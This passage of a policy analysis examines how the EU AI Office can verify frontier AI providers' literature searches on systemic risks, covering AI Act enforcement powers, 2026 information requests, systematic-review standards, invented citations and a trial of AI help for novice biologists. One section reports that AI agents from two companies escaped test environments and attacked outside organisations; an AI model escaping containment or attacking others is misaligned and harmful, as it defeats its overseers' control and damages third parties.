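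Both camps have an interest in the outcome. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl accuse large technology companies of lobbying to water down the Code, according to Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*. This is a reason to treat the companies' objections with caution, though it doesn't show that any particular check would work. On the other side, *Frontier AI Auditing* has contributors from METR and Apollo Research, two organisations that test AI models and that Homewood and colleagues name as possible reviewers. Even Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could turn into a "checkbox exercise". To prevent that, they want a body that supervises the auditors and can withdraw their accreditation, like the one that oversees auditors of listed companies in the United States.

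### Judging the conclusion

A search for evidence is only a means of rating risk correctly. It hardly matters to the public that staff missed a study if the provider's rating is right, and a well-documented search won't help anyone if the rating is wrong. So officials with limited time might do better to ask whether the risk is in fact acceptable, by testing the model, checking its security and watching what happens after release.

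This view has no obvious advocate on the question of external evidence, so it has to be pieced together, partly from industry papers. *Key opportunities for improvement* asks for measures that are "outcome oriented" and let providers choose the methods that suit their model. In its February 2025 paper, Google asked the drafters to set objectives "without prescribing how to achieve that", and preferred independent testing to mandatory third-party risk assessments. These companies wanted freedom over their methods, but they weren't asking for the other half of the view, which is that the AI Office should test their models more often.

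The Code also supplies some of it. In one recital, signatories recognise that a provider may show "equal or superior safety or security outcomes" by other, more efficient means, and that such methods should be considered for wider use. Measure 7.2 requires a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, and Christoph worries that enforcement might yield "paperwork that satisfies a legal requirement without generating actionable safety information". He doesn't say that officials should ignore how companies work, but an official who shares his worry might well start with the justification and the test results.

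In the example, this approach could work without anyone finding the study. Officials or evaluators might ask the model for help with difficult laboratory techniques to see whether its instructions are good enough for a beginner to follow, which even a complete literature search would not settle. If they are, the low rating would look doubtful however the provider had searched. If the instructions are useless, the missed study would matter much less, because the model can't supply what the study's participants learned from.

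But a provider that missed the study had less reason to test laboratory instructions at all. An official who reads only the results sees forty pages of competent tests, and she won't notice that one is missing unless she knows the literature herself. The experts who chaired the drafting of the safety chapter doubted that the AI Office was set up for this. In their statement of July 2025, they wrote that it was "nobody's job" there to scan developments at the frontier and consider what they meant for its work, and they recommended a special unit to do so. Without one, an AI Office that judges conclusions will often depend on the provider's own choice of literature.

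Outcomes are also a poor guide when the harm is rare. If the risk that someone uses the model in a biological attack is low, two years will probably pass without one, and that is almost as likely if the risk is five times as high. Officials can learn more from near misses, such as a user who got most of the way to an attack before a safeguard stopped him. Yet *Key Considerations* asks the drafters to drop compulsory reporting of near misses, because it says the AI Act covers only confirmed incidents. The same lobbying entry thus asks both for rules that look at outcomes and for permission to withhold some of the best evidence about them. The final Code kept near misses, for instance among the patterns that signatories must mention when they report a related serious incident.

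An official can improve on this by using the conclusion to decide what to look up. Measure 7.2 also requires the Model Report to set out the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. In the example, an honest provider would write that its rating depends on untrained people being unable to learn laboratory skills from text. The official then has one assumption to check and might find the study in an afternoon. This only works if the provider states its assumptions precisely, because a vague one ("the threat landscape remains stable") gives her nothing to search for.

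### The missed study

The other two approaches are reading an account of the search and testing the search itself, and how well they would work depends on how the provider missed the study. An official who judges the rating doesn't need to know this, because the rating is equally wrong in each case.

| What went wrong | Reading a written account | Testing the search |
|---|---|---|
| Staff barely searched | The account may look fine until the official asks for records | Staff have little to show, and a repeat search soon finds the study |
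| Staff used one English-language database, and the study was in French | The gap shows if the account names the database | A repeat finds the study only if the reviewer looks further than staff did |
| Staff found the study and set it aside as irrelevant | The decision stays hidden unless the account covers rejected papers | The decision shows if staff kept their results or remember it in an interview |
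| Staff relied on a review from before the study came out | The gap shows if the account gives the date of the search | A repeat search up to the present finds the study |

The second and fourth failures are the easiest to detect. If an official knew which databases the company searched and when, she could spot either gap in minutes, although she would still have to search for any evidence the company missed. In the first and third failures, the company did little work or made a bad decision, and a written account will rarely reveal this, even if its author is honest. People seldom describe their own search as perfunctory, and they see no reason to mention a paper they thought irrelevant.

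Timing matters as well, since the provider could have changed its tests and safeguards if someone had found the study before the release. Unless the provider sends its Model Report early, the official will read it too late to prevent the release, though she may catch the mistake within weeks. Outsiders could catch it earlier if they reviewed the search before the release. But under the yearly reviews that Homewood and colleagues suggest, the model might be on sale for most of a year before outsiders reviewed the search. Brundage and colleagues would add reviews triggered by major changes, including new releases. The AI Office would normally test the model only after the report, and monitoring can reveal the mistake only once people are using the model, which could be too late if the risk is a biological weapon.

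Reading an account takes the AI Office a few hours per risk, and writing it takes the company perhaps an extra day or two. Re-running a search would probably take a specialist some days, plus the time of the staff who answer questions, and a full audit of the company would take far longer. Testing the model takes the most time, since even a team that already has access and equipment may need the Code's 20 business days for one evaluation. But officials learn about much more than one missed study from a model test, so it would be unfair to count all of that time against this case.

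These costs may make the light approach look better than it is, because they leave out the mistakes it misses. If most providers search properly, the AI Office would waste much effort by repeating their searches. If several don't, repeating a handful of searches on the most serious risks might be the best use of a specialist's month. Nobody outside the companies knows how many providers search properly, and reading written accounts is a poor way to find out.

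### Where the views part

People who agreed on all the facts of the example could still disagree about four things:

- Powers. Someone who trusts written accounts needs the AI Office to have a right to documents, and someone who would judge the conclusion needs it to have access to the model. Testing the search may require more, such as a right to question staff and outside experts. Homewood and colleagues wrote about voluntary reviews, which a company can decline.
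- Detectability. Outside checks are worth paying for only if a reviewer can tell a thorough search from a poor one, and can do so without simply preferring her own choice of papers. Those who would judge the conclusion tend to doubt this. They need to explain, in turn, how officials can recognise a wrong rating for a harm that has never happened.
- Reviewers. The candidates include AI Office staff, independent scientists, accounting firms and organisations that already test models for the companies. Some of them know the subject, some know how to check records and some depend on the industry for their income. A shortage of people who combine the right knowledge with independence would weaken the case for outside checks, and also the case for having officials judge the science themselves.
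- Effects on conduct. Supporters of outside checks expect staff to search more carefully if they know that someone may repeat the search. Their opponents expect staff to search much as before, write longer accounts of it and put less in their private notes.

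## What the AI Office can demand, and what it has demanded so far

The official who received the one-sentence literature review can demand the provider's search records in writing, and the European Commission can fine the provider for a false answer. But she can't enter the provider's offices or require its biologists to talk to her. Her powers come from a few articles in the AI Act and took effect on 2 August 2026.

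### From dialogue to a formal request

The AI Office usually begins by holding "technical compliance dialogues" with providers. The European Commission describes these as a first tool of choice in *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, and adds that the AI Office may use its formal powers if the dialogues are not sufficient.

Under the Act, the AI Office may also hold a structured dialogue with a provider before it requests information, access to a model or corrective measures. The dialogue that precedes a request for access has the broadest scope. According to *Article 92*, a page in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the AI Office may use it to ask about internal testing, safeguards and "other internal procedures and measures" that the provider has taken to mitigate systemic risks. A literature search is an internal procedure, although a lawyer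 might object that it is meant to assess risk, not mitigate it. The provider can also decline to discuss its search, because refusing a dialogue isn't on the Act's list of conduct that can lead to a fine.

A request for information is much harder to refuse. The European Commission's *Article 91* allows the Commission to ask a provider for the documents it has drawn up under Articles 53 and 55, or for "any additional information that is necessary" to assess its compliance. The request must state its legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers.

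The right to request "additional information" is the useful part of this power for checking external evidence. The Code doesn't oblige a provider to write a report on its search, so a request limited to existing documents would often produce nothing. An official can ask which databases staff searched, on which dates and with which terms, who read the results, how long that took and which papers they set aside. The provider has to answer even if it has never compiled those facts.

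A provider might object that the Commission may request only what it needs to assess compliance with the Act, and that the measure on external evidence is in a voluntary Code. As with the Model Report, this objection is weak when the provider's own risk estimate relies on the literature and stronger when the estimate relies on laboratory tests.

The AI Office cannot obtain notes by request if staff deleted them or never made them. The provider would then have to tell the Office that it has none, which would be awkward for a signatory because the Code requires signatories to keep track of the processes in their risk assessments.

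### Staff, consulted experts and premises

Only the provider or its representative has to answer a request under Article 91, which limits what the official can learn about a search.

| What the official might want | Can she compel it? |
|---|---|
| Search logs, lists of results and notes on rejected papers | Yes, if they exist and she needs them to assess compliance |
| Written answers about who searched, when and for how long | Yes, from the company |
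| Interviews with the staff who searched | No, though the company may offer them in a dialogue |
| Answers from outside experts whom the company consulted | No, but she can ask the company for its correspondence with them |
| Entry to the company's offices | No, when the subject is its duties as the provider of a model |

Lawyers may answer on a provider's behalf, although the provider remains fully responsible if the answers are incomplete, incorrect or misleading. The official will therefore usually receive one agreed account. Unlike an auditor, she can't question two biologists separately and notice that one remembers three weeks of reading and the other an afternoon. She can partly make up for this by asking for material staff produced at the time, such as emails, calendar entries and download records, which are harder to reconcile afterwards with a false account.

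The AI Office can inspect premises, but only for a different purpose. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026. Its new Article 75a, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows remote and on-site inspections concerning certain AI systems, meaning finished products such as chatbots. The article covers most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. According to the legal news service Mondaq, the AI Office can interview any person subject to the investigation during such an inspection.

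A company that sells a chatbot built on its own model therefore has two sets of duties under the same supervisor. Officials could inspect its offices if they suspected that the chatbot broke the Act's rules for AI systems, but not to find out how staff assessed the biological weapons risk of its model. They have to tell the company the subject and purpose of the investigation, so they could hardly use a chatbot inspection to go through the model team's reading notes. If they came across an email showing that a literature review was a sham, the AI Office could follow up with a request under Article 91, though a court might not let the Commission rely on the email itself.

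The Commission published draft rules on proceedings on 12 October 2026, but these don't fill the gap. *EU draft lets AI Office restart 5-year fining clock* (Rijo, 2026) reports that they implement Articles 75c and 75d, which belong to the new regime for AI systems. The draft rules cover access to the Commission's file, business secrets and time limits for fines. The consultation ran until 9 November, and the Commission planned to adopt the rules before the end of the year.

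The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) already sets separate procedural rules for model providers. The trade association CCIA Europe asked for changes to the draft in its *Consultation on detailed arrangements on GPAI model evaluations and proceedings* (2026). The final version entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026). It covers how the Commission gets access to a model, appoints independent experts and conducts a case that may end in a fine. It contains no power to inspect premises or question staff.

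### Testing the model and ordering changes

Under Article 92, the AI Office may evaluate a model itself, after consulting the AI Board, when the information from an Article 91 request isn't sufficient to assess compliance or when it wants to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after an alert from the Scientific Panel.

Under the European Commission's July rules, the access may include the model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that determine how the model behaves), its source code and the infrastructure that hosts it. It may extend to every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission can also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. But all of this is access to a model, which doesn't include a folder of papers on pathogens, even if the official would find it useful.

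The threat of an evaluation can still help her. If the provider can't explain why it rated the biological weapons risk as low, the AI Office can treat the answer as insufficient and test whether the model gives beginners usable laboratory instructions. Few companies would want outsiders working with their model weights, so a provider has good reason to fully answer questions about what it has read. But the threat is credible only if the AI Office has enough evaluators to carry it out.

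The Commission's power to order changes is less useful for external evidence. The European Commission's *Article 93* lists three kinds of measure that it may request:

- steps to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation and copyright
- mitigation measures, if an evaluation of the model has raised serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk
- restricting the model's availability, withdrawing it or recalling it

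The first item does not cover Article 55, which contains the duty to assess systemic risk. Mitigation measures are safeguards against a risk, and a literature review would be hard to count as one. So the Commission has no clear power to order a provider to redo its search. It could fine the provider for breaching Article 55 or, in an extreme case, take the model off the market, but the obvious remedy for a poor search is to have the provider do it again.

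This may matter little in practice. A provider that faces a fine over its risk assessment has a strong reason to repeat the search without an order. During a structured dialogue, it can also offer commitments to implement mitigation measures, and the Commission may make those commitments binding. The provider could include a better search in its offer.

The July rules allow the Commission to order interim measures before completing a full case, including keeping a model off the market, where there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. It needs only a prima facie finding of an infringement, meaning one that looks justified at first sight. If an official found the missed laboratory study a week before a release, she might argue for such an order, but she would also have to show that the provider had probably broken the Act and not merely overlooked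 a paper.

### When an answer is itself an offence

The European Commission's *Article 101* caps every kind of fine on a model provider at 3% of its worldwide annual turnover in the previous financial year or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of EUR 20 billion, the cap is EUR 600 million. The EUR 15 million figure applies only to companies with a turnover below EUR 500 million.

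Christoph gives a lower maximum fine, 1% of turnover or EUR 7.5 million, for providers that fail to answer a request or deny access to a model. Article 101 has no lower tier. The same figures appear in Mondaq's account of Article 99, which concerns misleading answers about AI systems, so he may have carried them over from there.

The Commission can therefore fine a provider as much for lying about a literature search as for skipping it, and the lie would probably be easier to prove. The Commission only has to compare the provider's answer with what happened. Fining a provider for a poor search requires showing that its risk assessment fell short of Article 55, and there is no fixed standard for how much reading is enough. In both cases, the provider must have acted intentionally or negligently.

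Whether an answer counts as false or incomplete depends heavily on the question. Suppose a provider's staff spent one afternoon with a search engine. If an AI Office official asks whether they reviewed the literature, "Staff carried out a literature review" might pass as a full answer. If she asks for dates, databases and hours, the same answer is incomplete. Answering "six weeks" would be incorrect, and it would be misleading to present forty papers that staff downloaded but never opened as papers they had read. A provider that no longer knows how long the search took is safer saying so than guessing.

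It is less clear whether the Commission could fine a provider in the same way for a misleading sentence in its Model Report, which the provider sends without a request. Article 101 covers a provider that failed to comply with a request under Article 91 "or supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The quoted words could cover anything a provider tells the Commission, or only its replies to requests. The narrower reading fits better with the rule that each request must warn the provider of the fines. The Commission can avoid the problem by asking about the doubtful sentence in a formal request. If the provider repeats a misleading claim in its reply, Article 101 covers it on either reading.

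Under the July rules, the Commission can impose a fine within five years of the conduct. Each request for information or invitation to a structured dialogue restarts that period, up to a limit of ten years. Time during which a case is before the Court of Justice doesn't count toward the limit. A provider that deletes its search notes before the period ends may have to defend the search without them.

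Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the provider its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. It must also take into account any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice. Afterwards, the Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### Complaints, whistleblowers and the Scientific Panel

A provider's well-written account of its search gives the official no reason to ask precise questions, but a report from someone who saw how staff did the search might. When enforcement began, the Commission introduced a Complaint Tool and a Whistleblower Tool, and the news site Verdict reports that both have confidentiality measures. Useful reports could come from a biologist who did the reading in an afternoon, or from an outside specialist who learns that the provider described a ten-minute phone call with them as an "expert consultation".

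A whistleblower's report wouldn't prove that the provider had broken Article 55, but it would show the AI Office what to ask for. If the whistleblower says that staff copied the literature review from the previous model's file, the Office can request the search results with their dates. The provider must then admit what happened or risk a fine for a false answer. However, if only two people did the search, a very precise request may reveal which of them spoke to the Office. Asking for the same records on several risks, or from several companies, would hide the source better.

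Article 89 of the Act also lets downstream providers, the businesses that build a model into their own products, lodge a complaint alleging an infringement. According to Mondaq, a well-supported complaint can be the factual basis for an inquiry. These businesses are unlikely to know how the model's developer searched the literature, but they may notice a type of misuse that the developer should have foreseen in its risk assessment.

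The Scientific Panel, the Act's body of independent experts, is more likely to notice that a study is missing. According to the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert" if it has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it meets the conditions for classification as a model with systemic risk. A poor search isn't a ground for an alert. In the example, a biologist on the panel who knew the laboratory study could argue that the model poses a concrete risk because untrained people can now learn the technique from text. The alert would contain the study, and the AI Office could then ask the provider whether it had read the study.

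The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) requires a majority of the panel's members to support an alert. If all 60 seats are filled, 31 experts would have to agree that the risk is concrete. The AI Office must process a complete alert within two weeks, either launching a measure under Articles 91 to 93 or closing the alert. A majority would be hard to get over a single missed paper, so alerts will probably be rare and will concern the model more than the provider's search for evidence.

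The panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf. The panel member acting as rapporteur for a task needs the support of a third of the panel, which is 20 experts if it is full, and must show that the task can't be done without the information and that the request goes no further than necessary. The AI Office may refuse if it finds the request unnecessary or disproportionate. If it agrees, only the rapporteur and the contributors to the task see the reply. This could let people who know the literature see a provider's search log, which neither a complaint nor an alert does directly.

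### The first requests, in August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests about three weeks after its powers took effect. Mondaq dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. The earlier date seems more reliable because Mätzler's firm represents model providers and he describes seeing the AI Office's supervision at first hand. It was also a Monday, while 29 August was a Saturday. The letters may have gone out on more than one day, or 29 August may be when the news spread.

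The accounts also seem to differ on whether providers had to reply. Mondaq calls the requests legally binding, while Mätzler reports that they were titled "Simple request for information". For AI systems, Article 75a distinguishes a simple request, which the recipient may ignore, from a binding request by decision. Under Article 91, which makes no such distinction, providers "shall supply the information requested" and can be fined for not complying. The letters were therefore most likely binding despite their title, unless they described a reply as voluntary.

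One set of letters concerned safety and security, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts With AI Lab Security Requests* (2026), which relays a report by the news outlet Euractiv. The Commission asked how companies protect their models from theft by people or by other AI systems, and how they secure the physical infrastructure. It also asked what access they give external evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations and how they monitor use after release. Another set, about copyright and summaries of training data, went to more than 30 companies.

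None of the reported questions was about external evidence. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their obligations under Article 55. Some of those could have covered external evidence, because the duty to assess risk comes from that article. The closest reported question is the one about evaluators' recommendations, since it concerns whether a company acts on what outsiders tell it. Evaluators test the company's own model, so their findings aren't external evidence, but an official could ask the same question about a published study.

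The omission probably reflects priorities more than a view that literature reviews don't matter, since stolen model weights are a more urgent problem than an inadequate review. Not every provider received a request. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, explained that the Commission had already been in close dialogue with some of them. Those conversations may have included unreported questions about searches.

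### The October requests to OpenAI and Anthropic

In October, the Commission sent further requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after AI agents from both companies had broken out of test environments and attacked outside organisations, including the model-hosting platform Hugging Face. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged the documents insufficient. Her outlet, The Next Web, hadn't verified the report. If the report is right, the AI Office moved from dialogue to formal powers, as it had said it would.

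Bloomberg reported in early December that the Commission had asked for more details of the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations based in the EU. Its unnamed sources said the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies, possibly that month, although the decision could slip to January. The Commission had announced no proceedings, and a spokesperson said only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies.

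Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. This is the first reported case in which the quality of a risk assessment may be at issue. External evidence could become relevant if the Commission argues that a company should have foreseen an escape. The Commission might cite material that was already public, such as research on agents that evade restrictions or reports of earlier incidents elsewhere. The company would then have to show that its staff had looked for such material and taken it into account.

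But the Commission may not need that argument. It could base a case on weak barriers around the test environment, or on monitoring that failed to catch the agents in time. Those failures are easier to document than a provider's failure to read relevant research, and the companies have already disclosed the incidents.

### Models used only in internal research

Both companies could object that the AI Act doesn't cover what happened. According to Constantin, lawyers say that the Act's research exemption excludes testing. Article 2, as worded in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), applies the Act to providers "placing on the market" general-purpose models in the EU. Recital 97 also supports the objection. It excludes models from the definition of general-purpose models if companies use them before release for the "sole purpose of research, development and prototyping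 activities", as quoted in gdpr.blog.hu's *Deep dive into the AI Act part 7* (2024).

The objection is strongest for a model that the company was only testing and had never released. The legislators chose to have the duties begin at release, and an experiment does not become a release because it goes wrong. If the Commission can treat a laboratory accident as a breach, companies may reasonably question the purpose of the exemption.

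The Commission has several possible replies, which depend on facts it may now be collecting. If the model was already on the market when its agents escaped, it doesn't fit the recital's description. If staff also used an unreleased model for everyday work, research wasn't its sole purpose. The recital also preserves the obligations that apply once a model goes on the market. A company that later releases the model must assess its risks, and an assessment that left out an escape during testing would be hard to defend.

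The companies might also argue that the Commission can't fine them for conduct in July, before its fining power took effect on 2 August. But the duties had applied for almost a year by July, and the limitation period runs for five years from the conduct. A court would have to decide whether such fines are allowed.

The exemption still lets the AI Office check how a provider looked for external evidence before a release. Staff do most of their reading while the model is in development, but the provider must have assessed the risks by the time it places the model on the market, so the AI Office can ask about that reading afterwards. If the exemption also covers a company that develops a powerful model and only uses it internally, that company has no duty under the Act to search for evidence about the model's risks, and the AI Office has no search to check.

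### What would settle the question of powers

A decision that a provider broke Article 55 because its risk assessment was inadequate would show most clearly what the Commission expects. If the provider challenged the decision, the Court of Justice could decide whether Article 55 requires a proper search for external evidence and how far the Commission may second-guess a provider's search. A case against OpenAI or Anthropic could also settle the dispute over internal research, but it might not address literature reviews if the Commission based it on security failures.

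None of this is likely to happen quickly. Christoph notes that the Commission's early proceedings against large platforms under the Digital Services Act produced no fines in their first year. A case may also end without a ruling. If a provider offers commitments and the Commission makes them binding, the Commission can declare that there are no further grounds for action, much as in competition cases, where a company can settle without a formal finding of infringement. That might improve the provider's safeguards sooner than a court case would, but it would not settle what counts as an adequate risk assessment for other companies.

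A narrower dispute could settle the point that matters most to the official, which is whether Article 91 covers a provider's search logs and notes on rejected papers. Suppose she requests these records, the provider refuses, arguing that they aren't "necessary" to assess its compliance, and the Commission fines it for refusing. The Court could then decide whether Article 91 covers them without deciding how much reading is enough. The AI Office could start such a case with a single letter, without waiting for an incident.

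## Telling a thorough literature search from a perfunctory one

Suppose the official requests the provider's records and receives a 20-page literature review on biological weapons, with 120 references and a list of the databases that staff searched. She can check some of it without knowing any biology, for example by looking up the references and comparing the dates. But she can't tell from the review which papers staff never found. For that, she needs someone who already knows the literature or will search it again.

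### Standards for medical reviews

Doctors have the same problem. They base treatments on systematic reviews, which use explicit methods to find and combine the studies on a question, and they can't watch the reviewers search. Page, McKenzie and colleagues (2021), in *The PRISMA 2020 statement*, therefore list 27 items that the authors of such a review should report. For the search, authors should give:

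- every database, website and other source they searched, with the date of the last search
- the full search terms for each database and website, including any filters
- the rules for including or excluding a study
- how many people screened the results, whether they worked independently and which automated tools they used
- the number of records left at each stage
- studies that seemed to qualify but that they left out, with the reasons

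According to *PRISMA 2020 explanation and elaboration*, this information should allow other people to replicate or update the review. Measure 7.3 of the Code doesn't require such a list, but the official can formally request the same items.

PRISMA covers reporting. *AMSTAR 2* (Shea, Reeves and colleagues, 2017) provides 16 questions for judging how well authors carried out a review, such as whether they settled their methods in advance, whether two people selected the studies separately and whether they justified their exclusions. A review that gives no information on a question gets a "No" rather than the benefit of the doubt. A provider that reported only that "staff carried out a literature review" would get a "No" on every question about the search.

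Page and colleagues wrote PRISMA mainly for studies of health treatments, though they expect many of its items to suit other subjects. Research on AI risk moves faster than most medical research and often appears as preprints, which are papers posted online before peer review. Some PRISMA items therefore suit AI risk research better than others.

| Medical requirement | Fit with research on AI risk |
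|---|---|
| Named sources and full search terms | Good, if the sources include preprint servers and company reports as well as journals |
| Date of the last search | Good, and more important than in medicine because findings about AI models age within months |
| Written rules for including studies | Good, if the rules admit preprints, which PRISMA counts as reports |
| Excluded studies, with reasons | Good for studies that conflict with the provider's risk rating, but too slow for every paper that staff glanced at |
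| Methods settled before the search | Partial, because new terms and new models appear while staff are searching, though they can note each change with its date |
| Two people who screen separately | Worth the cost for the gravest risks, and hard for a small company to afford for all of them |

PRISMA also covers "living" reviews, which authors update continually. This approach would suit a provider that releases several models a year, because staff could keep one review per risk and log the date and result of each update. The log would also show whether an earlier review was still recent enough to reuse.

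A complete record lets others check a search, but the search may still be poor. Page and colleagues say that nobody should use PRISMA to judge how well a review was conducted, and Shea and colleagues say that good reporting may reflect writing ability more than the quality of the work.

### Long reviews written by AI

A long review with many references used to be a fair sign that somebody had spent weeks reading, but anyone can now produce one in minutes. In an experiment described in *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026), researchers had a Claude model rate a collection of papers by relevance and write a 1,500-word review of the highest-rated ones. The review "seemed competent" at first, but they found its weaknesses when they compared it with versions in which people had done more of the work.

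*Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?* (Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues, 2026) tested AI tools against an earlier systematic search, led by Schultz, that had found 102 articles mentioning the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings storms to western Europe. In July and August 2026, five AI tools received the same instructions to find these articles. The best tool found 42, and all five together found 57.

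Paywalls explained much of the shortfall. When two of the tools searched again through a university library login, one found 82 articles instead of 42, and the other found 79 instead of 15. An official could ask whether the provider's staff, or the AI tools they used, had access to subscription journals. The official has no reason to object to the tools themselves, since with a login they found about four-fifths of the articles. But the tools were searching for one exact phrase, which is easy, and no single phrase would find all the evidence on AI and biological weapons.

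One tool reported that 35 articles had passed its screening but named only 16, so nobody could check the other 19. The official has the same problem when a provider writes "we screened 277 records and found 35 relevant" without listing the relevant ones, so she needs the list more than the totals.

Al Kalbani and colleagues then gave all 102 articles to three tools. Every tool recognised the 18 articles that dealt substantially with the Spanish plume, but the tools also classed as substantial between 40% and 79% of the 84 articles that mentioned it only in passing. If an AI tool compiled the provider's 120 references, many of the papers may barely touch on biological weapons. Two experts scored the tools' reviews without knowing which tool had written which, and found them largely accurate but short on insight.

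Academics already complain about AI-written literature surveys. *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers* (2025) describes surveys that repeat one another, lack a structure of their own and cite works that nobody can find.

### Checking the references

The official can begin by looking up all 120 titles in the large academic databases. If a title doesn't turn up, she should ask the provider for a copy before drawing any conclusion, because government reports and foreign journals are often missing from these databases and people mistype titles.

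Invented references have become much more common since people began writing with AI. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers. Some references were impossible to match even before AI writing tools spread, so they counted only the increase above that level. They estimated that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. These were spread thinly over many papers, so a few wholly fabricated manuscripts can't explain the rise.

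Other studies also find that invented references are becoming more common, though their counts differ greatly. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises a *Lancet* study by Topaz and colleagues, who found invented references in one in 2,828 biomedical papers in 2023 and one in 277 in early 2026. They found 4,046 such references over the whole period, about half of what Zhao and colleagues estimate for a single month in one biomedical archive, perhaps because the *Lancet* team counted only clear cases. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, half of them from the latest event. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 3 invented references in one conference's 2025 proceedings and 17 in the next year's, each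 confirmed by hand.

Review before publication doesn't reliably remove invented references. Zhao and colleagues traced preprints with invented references to the versions that journals later published, and 85.3% of those references were still there. So a biologist at the provider could have copied one from a respectable journal, but it would still suggest that she never opened the paper she cited.

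However, a list with no invented references is only weak evidence of a thorough search. In three of the four collections, fewer than 0.4% of references were invented in August 2025, and at that rate a list of 120 would contain fewer than one on average. In earlier experiments, between 19.9% and 91.4% of the references that researchers got from chatbots didn't exist. So if all 120 are real, the official can rule out the crudest method, pasting in a chatbot's suggestions unchecked, but little else.

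She should also check that the papers support what the provider says about them. She could pick 20 at random and compare each one with the sentence in the review that cites it. If the provider had misdescribed 12 of the 120 papers, a sample of 20 would include at least one of those about nine times out of ten. She may need a biologist to judge technical claims, but anyone can notice that a paper said to be about novices is about trained researchers.

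### Checking the dates

The AI Office can compare four dates: when staff last searched, when the newest paper on their list came out, when the provider settled its model tests and when it decided to release the model. If staff searched only after the tests were complete, their reading can't have informed the tests, which Measure 3.2 requires it to do. If they last searched long before the release, the review may have been out of date by then.

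The gap matters most when a field is moving fast, as COVID-19 research was in 2020. *Assessment of Duplicate Evidence in Systematic Reviews of Imaging Findings* examined 25 systematic reviews of scans of children with the disease. Among the reviews with the most studies, the most recent included only 9 of the 28 that qualified. Its search probably missed 4 of the other 19, and the remaining 15 came out after it.

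An official who finds a paper missing should therefore check the date of the search before she blames the people who did it. Suppose staff searched carefully in January 2026 and the provider released the model that September. They couldn't have found a paper published in February, but the provider still released the model without knowing about it. The fault would then be the decision not to search again, which is easier to correct than a careless search.

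The publication years of the listed papers can also help show how thoroughly staff searched. The AI tools that Al Kalbani and colleagues tested found 78% of the articles from 2020 onwards but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019, which are more often behind paywalls or available only as scanned images. A list with plenty of recent papers and few from the two decades before might mean that staff relied on what was free online. That would be a serious gap for biological weapons, because much of the research on laboratory technique predates chatbots. A list about AI agents would be recent even after a thorough search, because the subject is so new.

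If staff saved their search terms and results, the official can check the stated date by running the same search with that date as the cut-off. The number of results should be close to what staff recorded, but not identical, because databases add some papers after their publication date.

### Looking for a known study

A reviewer who knows the field can also list in advance some relevant papers that any decent search should find, then count how many the search found. Librarians test search terms this way, and *A practical guide to evaluating sensitivity of literature search strings* calls it benchmarking, or "relative recall".

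*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) is a good candidate for such a set. Unlike the invented laboratory study in the earlier example, it reports a real trial, which tested whether AI models help beginners in a laboratory. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks from June 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, participants worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals and a fully equipped laboratory but no instructions, and the people who assessed the results didn't know who had used AI.

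The main measure was whether a participant completed the three central tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference could easily be due to chance (P = 0.759).

A perfunctory file might mention the trial in one line, such as "a randomised trial found that AI does not help novices with laboratory work". This could pass a quick check because the reference is real and the line is close to the main result. But the trial was too small to support that claim, and the error matters for the risk rating. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to succeed. They calculated that, with so few successes in either group, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Their range for the ratio between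 the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

A thorough file would also report the results that point the other way. In the cell task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that just missed the usual threshold for significance (P = 0.059). People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task. Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that success on a typical task was about 1.4 times as high with AI (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose that analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than their preregistered result.

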